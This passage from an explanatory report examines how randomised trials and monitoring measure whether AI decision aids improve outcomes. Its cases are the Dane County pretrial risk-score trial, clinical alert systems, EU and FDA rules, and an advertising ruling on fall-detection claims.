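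The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judges chose a signature bond in 705 cases in each group. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions with the recommendations, and its counts show a shift in who received cash bail, so the equal totals don't establish that the judges ignored the score.

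| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Score recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Overall, seeing the score raised agreement with the recommendations from 70% to 76%.

To find out whether the new decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the outcome on a signature bond is missing for anyone given cash bail. But randomisation makes the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judges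 give signature bonds to more of these people in one group, they must be setting unnecessary cash bail for fewer of them.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people.

| | Score not shown | Score shown | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 620 | 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails |
| Signature bond, did not behave well | 150 | 140 | 10 fewer mistaken signature bonds |
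| Cash bail | 250 | 240 | Already counted in the rows above |

In this invented example, the score would have prevented 30 errors per 1,000 people, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown. The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. That is plausible here, but the lawyers on both sides also saw the score, and a lawyer could have mentioned it to a client.

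In the real data, showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had followed the score automatically, it would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. They found a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model since superseded, and prompted it for a decision.

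They then searched for cases in which judges should see the score. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. Even this rule lowered the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

Both papers used early data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Judges' decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But new crime occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

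Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. One is that the score separated people poorly by risk. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on one type of release but not on another.

If the second explanation is right, even a much better score would achieve little. Suppose seeing the score changes the decision in 10% of cases, and 5% of the people in those cases respond to bail. The outcome could then change in only 0.5% of all cases. The trial could easily have missed an effect that small, so Griffin and colleagues' statement that the score "simply had no effect" is too strong. Still, the trial gives good reason to doubt that the score brought the improvements the county had hoped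 for.

The county ended the comparison four years before the final report. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county manager announced that staff would provide the score in all eligible cases from January 3, 2020.

Dane County does not seem unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

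### Trials of clinical systems

Medicine has a longer tradition of randomised trials, but much of the evidence on clinical alerts still comes from non-randomised studies. Gao and colleagues describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system. Its use was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier and with better outcomes after adjustment for how ill patients were. An alert could plausibly save lives by prompting earlier antibiotics, but clinicians may also respond fastest to alerts about patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat, and adjustment may not remove that difference.

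Gao and colleagues also report a randomised trial in which 50 physicians reviewed standardised cases of chest pain. The physicians changed some decisions after seeing recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and their decisions became more accurate. This is good evidence that the advice can improve physicians' decisions, but no patient's treatment depended on the decisions in this trial.

Where researchers have measured outcomes, useful predictions have not always led to a benefit. Health IT Answers' *Lessons About Clinical AI* discusses a randomised trial that found no benefit from an intervention that included a prediction. According to the accompanying editorial, being able to predict something doesn't mean that anyone can do something about it. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites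 reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care.

Staff can matter as much as the model. McCradden and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a warning system that relied heavily on nurses to persuade care teams to respond to its output. A hospital that bought only the software would be introducing something different from what the first hospital used.

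Few studies of AI in healthcare are randomised trials. Health IT Answers' *Translational AI* estimates that there are about 100 such trials, compared with thousands of papers presenting models. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a search that found 1,048 studies of language models in real clinical settings between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

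### Monitoring with a comparison group

A trial shows what effect a system had with the staff, patients and equipment of the time, all of which can change. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the system still helps, because a useful warning prevents the outcome it predicts. Joshi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to keep measuring the system's effect on patients' outcomes.

This is hard to do if everyone has the system. Suppose the share of the plant's shifts that end in a trip rises from 20% to 27% in a hot summer. The alarm may have stopped working, or the weather may have made every shift more dangerous. If the plant had kept the alarm off during a random 10% of shifts, and 37% of those had ended in a trip, the manager would know that the alarm was still preventing about 10 trips per 100 shifts.

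In an ordinary season, the alarm cuts trips from 300 to 200 per 1,000 shifts, so turning it off for 10% of shifts to measure its effect causes about 10 extra trips per 1,000 shifts. After 1,000 shifts, the estimated benefit would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. After 5,000 shifts, the margin would be about 4 points, and the test would have caused about 50 extra trips in total.

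A plant might accept this if a trip means an hour of lost production, but not if it could injure someone. An organisation can reduce the problem by keeping the old version of the system for the comparison group, so that nobody gets less help than before. This comparison tests whether an update improves on the last version, but not whether having the system is still better than having none.

Joshi and colleagues also suggest "safe micro-randomization", in which an organisation repeatedly randomises small decisions, such as whether to send a particular alert, within limits that clinicians consider safe. The plant could randomise the alarm only at temperatures where engineers disagree about whether operators need it. That would cause fewer dangerous omissions, but the result would apply only to those temperatures.

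### Cost, delay and models that keep changing

In their review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials suit clinical AI badly because their design is fixed, they take a long time, and they can't accommodate algorithms that change. Joshi and colleagues, who favour testing by outcomes, acknowledge that trials are expensive and add that even adaptive trials, which change their design as results come in, may not keep up with the technology.

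Dane County's experience supports the complaint about delay, since more than six years passed between the first case and the final report. Assigning cases took two and a half years and following them up took two more. The randomisation was simple, as staff only had to check the last digit of a case number to decide whether to hand over a printout. A plant learns the outcome by the end of the shift, so its trial could be much faster. Joshi and colleagues similarly expect feedback on patients' outcomes to come sooner for AI systems than for drugs.

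Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. An organisation could randomise access to whatever version is current, but the result would be an average over all the versions, which could hide a bad one. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a regression discontinuity design for models that keep updating. This avoids withholding the system at random, but it still measures the effect only near the threshold.

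Many updates may not need a new trial. The plant can run the old and new versions in the background on the same shifts and count how often their recommendations differ. If they differ on 2% of shifts, and operators respond only to the recommendation they see, switching versions can't change the trip rate by more than 2 percentage points. With a difference on 30% of shifts, the earlier trial provides much less evidence about the new version.

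Health IT Answers' *Translational AI* accepts that nobody can run a trial for every combination of model and setting, but maintains that AI still needs the same kind of evidence as other healthcare tools. Researchers also need to make the trials they do run easier to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field lacks common standards and proposes 33 guidelines.

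### What laws and guidelines ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and some tools for courts and public services. Three of its articles address problems that arise in decision support:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
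- Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and warns about people relying too much on a system's output.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

None of these articles requires a developer to show that a system improves decisions or outcomes. They also don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

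American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This is a useful safeguard, but clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation without knowing what effect following it would have. Similarly, an operator could check the totals in the plant's log, find them correct, and still draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of reducing load.

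For software that does count as a medical device, McCradden and colleagues found in 2023 that regulators increasingly wanted evidence of clinical performance but did not specify how to gather it. Their example is IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it after a large observational study that measured its accuracy but did not test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight.

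Several sets of guidelines cover the development and reporting of medical AI. Joshi and colleagues describe what they contain and what they would add.

| Guidelines | What they ask for | What Joshi and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's Good Machine Learning Practice principles | Representative data, tests in clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring of performance and retraining risks | Monitoring of the effect on patients' outcomes |
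| TRIPOD+AI, for reports on prediction models | How the system will fit into care and inform decisions, and the reasons for modelling choices | An explanation of how the clinical use justifies the design and evaluation |
| DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, for clinical evaluations and trials | Design and evaluation choices in the context of the clinical use | New guidelines for monitoring and improvement after deployment |

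A reporting guideline sets out what researchers should disclose about a study, but doesn't oblige anyone to run one. CONSORT-AI applies only after a trial has been carried out, when the report should include details such as the system's version, how clinicians used it and what errors it made.

### An advertising ruling on a causal claim

An American advertising case came closer to requiring causal evidence. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in homes for older people. The National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisements as part of the industry's self-regulation, examined the company's claims on its own initiative. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) announced in August that the division had found the evidence did not support the unqualified claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls,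 risk, and costs while elevating care".

According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, the company had analysed more than 143,000 falls over five years in nearly 500 communities. But the company acknowledged in its own report that the data allowed "no causal attribution". Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* adds that caregivers had used the system's information to adjust residents' care, and that the studies did not separate the technology's contribution from the caregivers'.

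The same decision accepted a claim that the system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%" and related emergency visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve". Kilpatrick Townsend explains that the claim survived because it covered only communities using the product. That distinction is unconvincing, because limiting a claim to certain communities doesn't turn an association into an effect. Suppose falls in those communities dropped 40%, from 1,000 to 600 a year, but better staffing would have reduced them to 700 anyway. The system would have prevented 100 falls, or about 14% of the 700 that would otherwise have happened.

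The division's findings are recommendations, which SafelyYou said it would follow. They don't require a company to run a trial, since it can drop the word "proven" instead. A company that wanted to keep the claim could install the system first in randomly chosen communities and compare falls there with falls in communities still waiting for it. The trial would not need to separate the AI's effect from the caregivers', because the system prevents falls partly through what caregivers do with its information.
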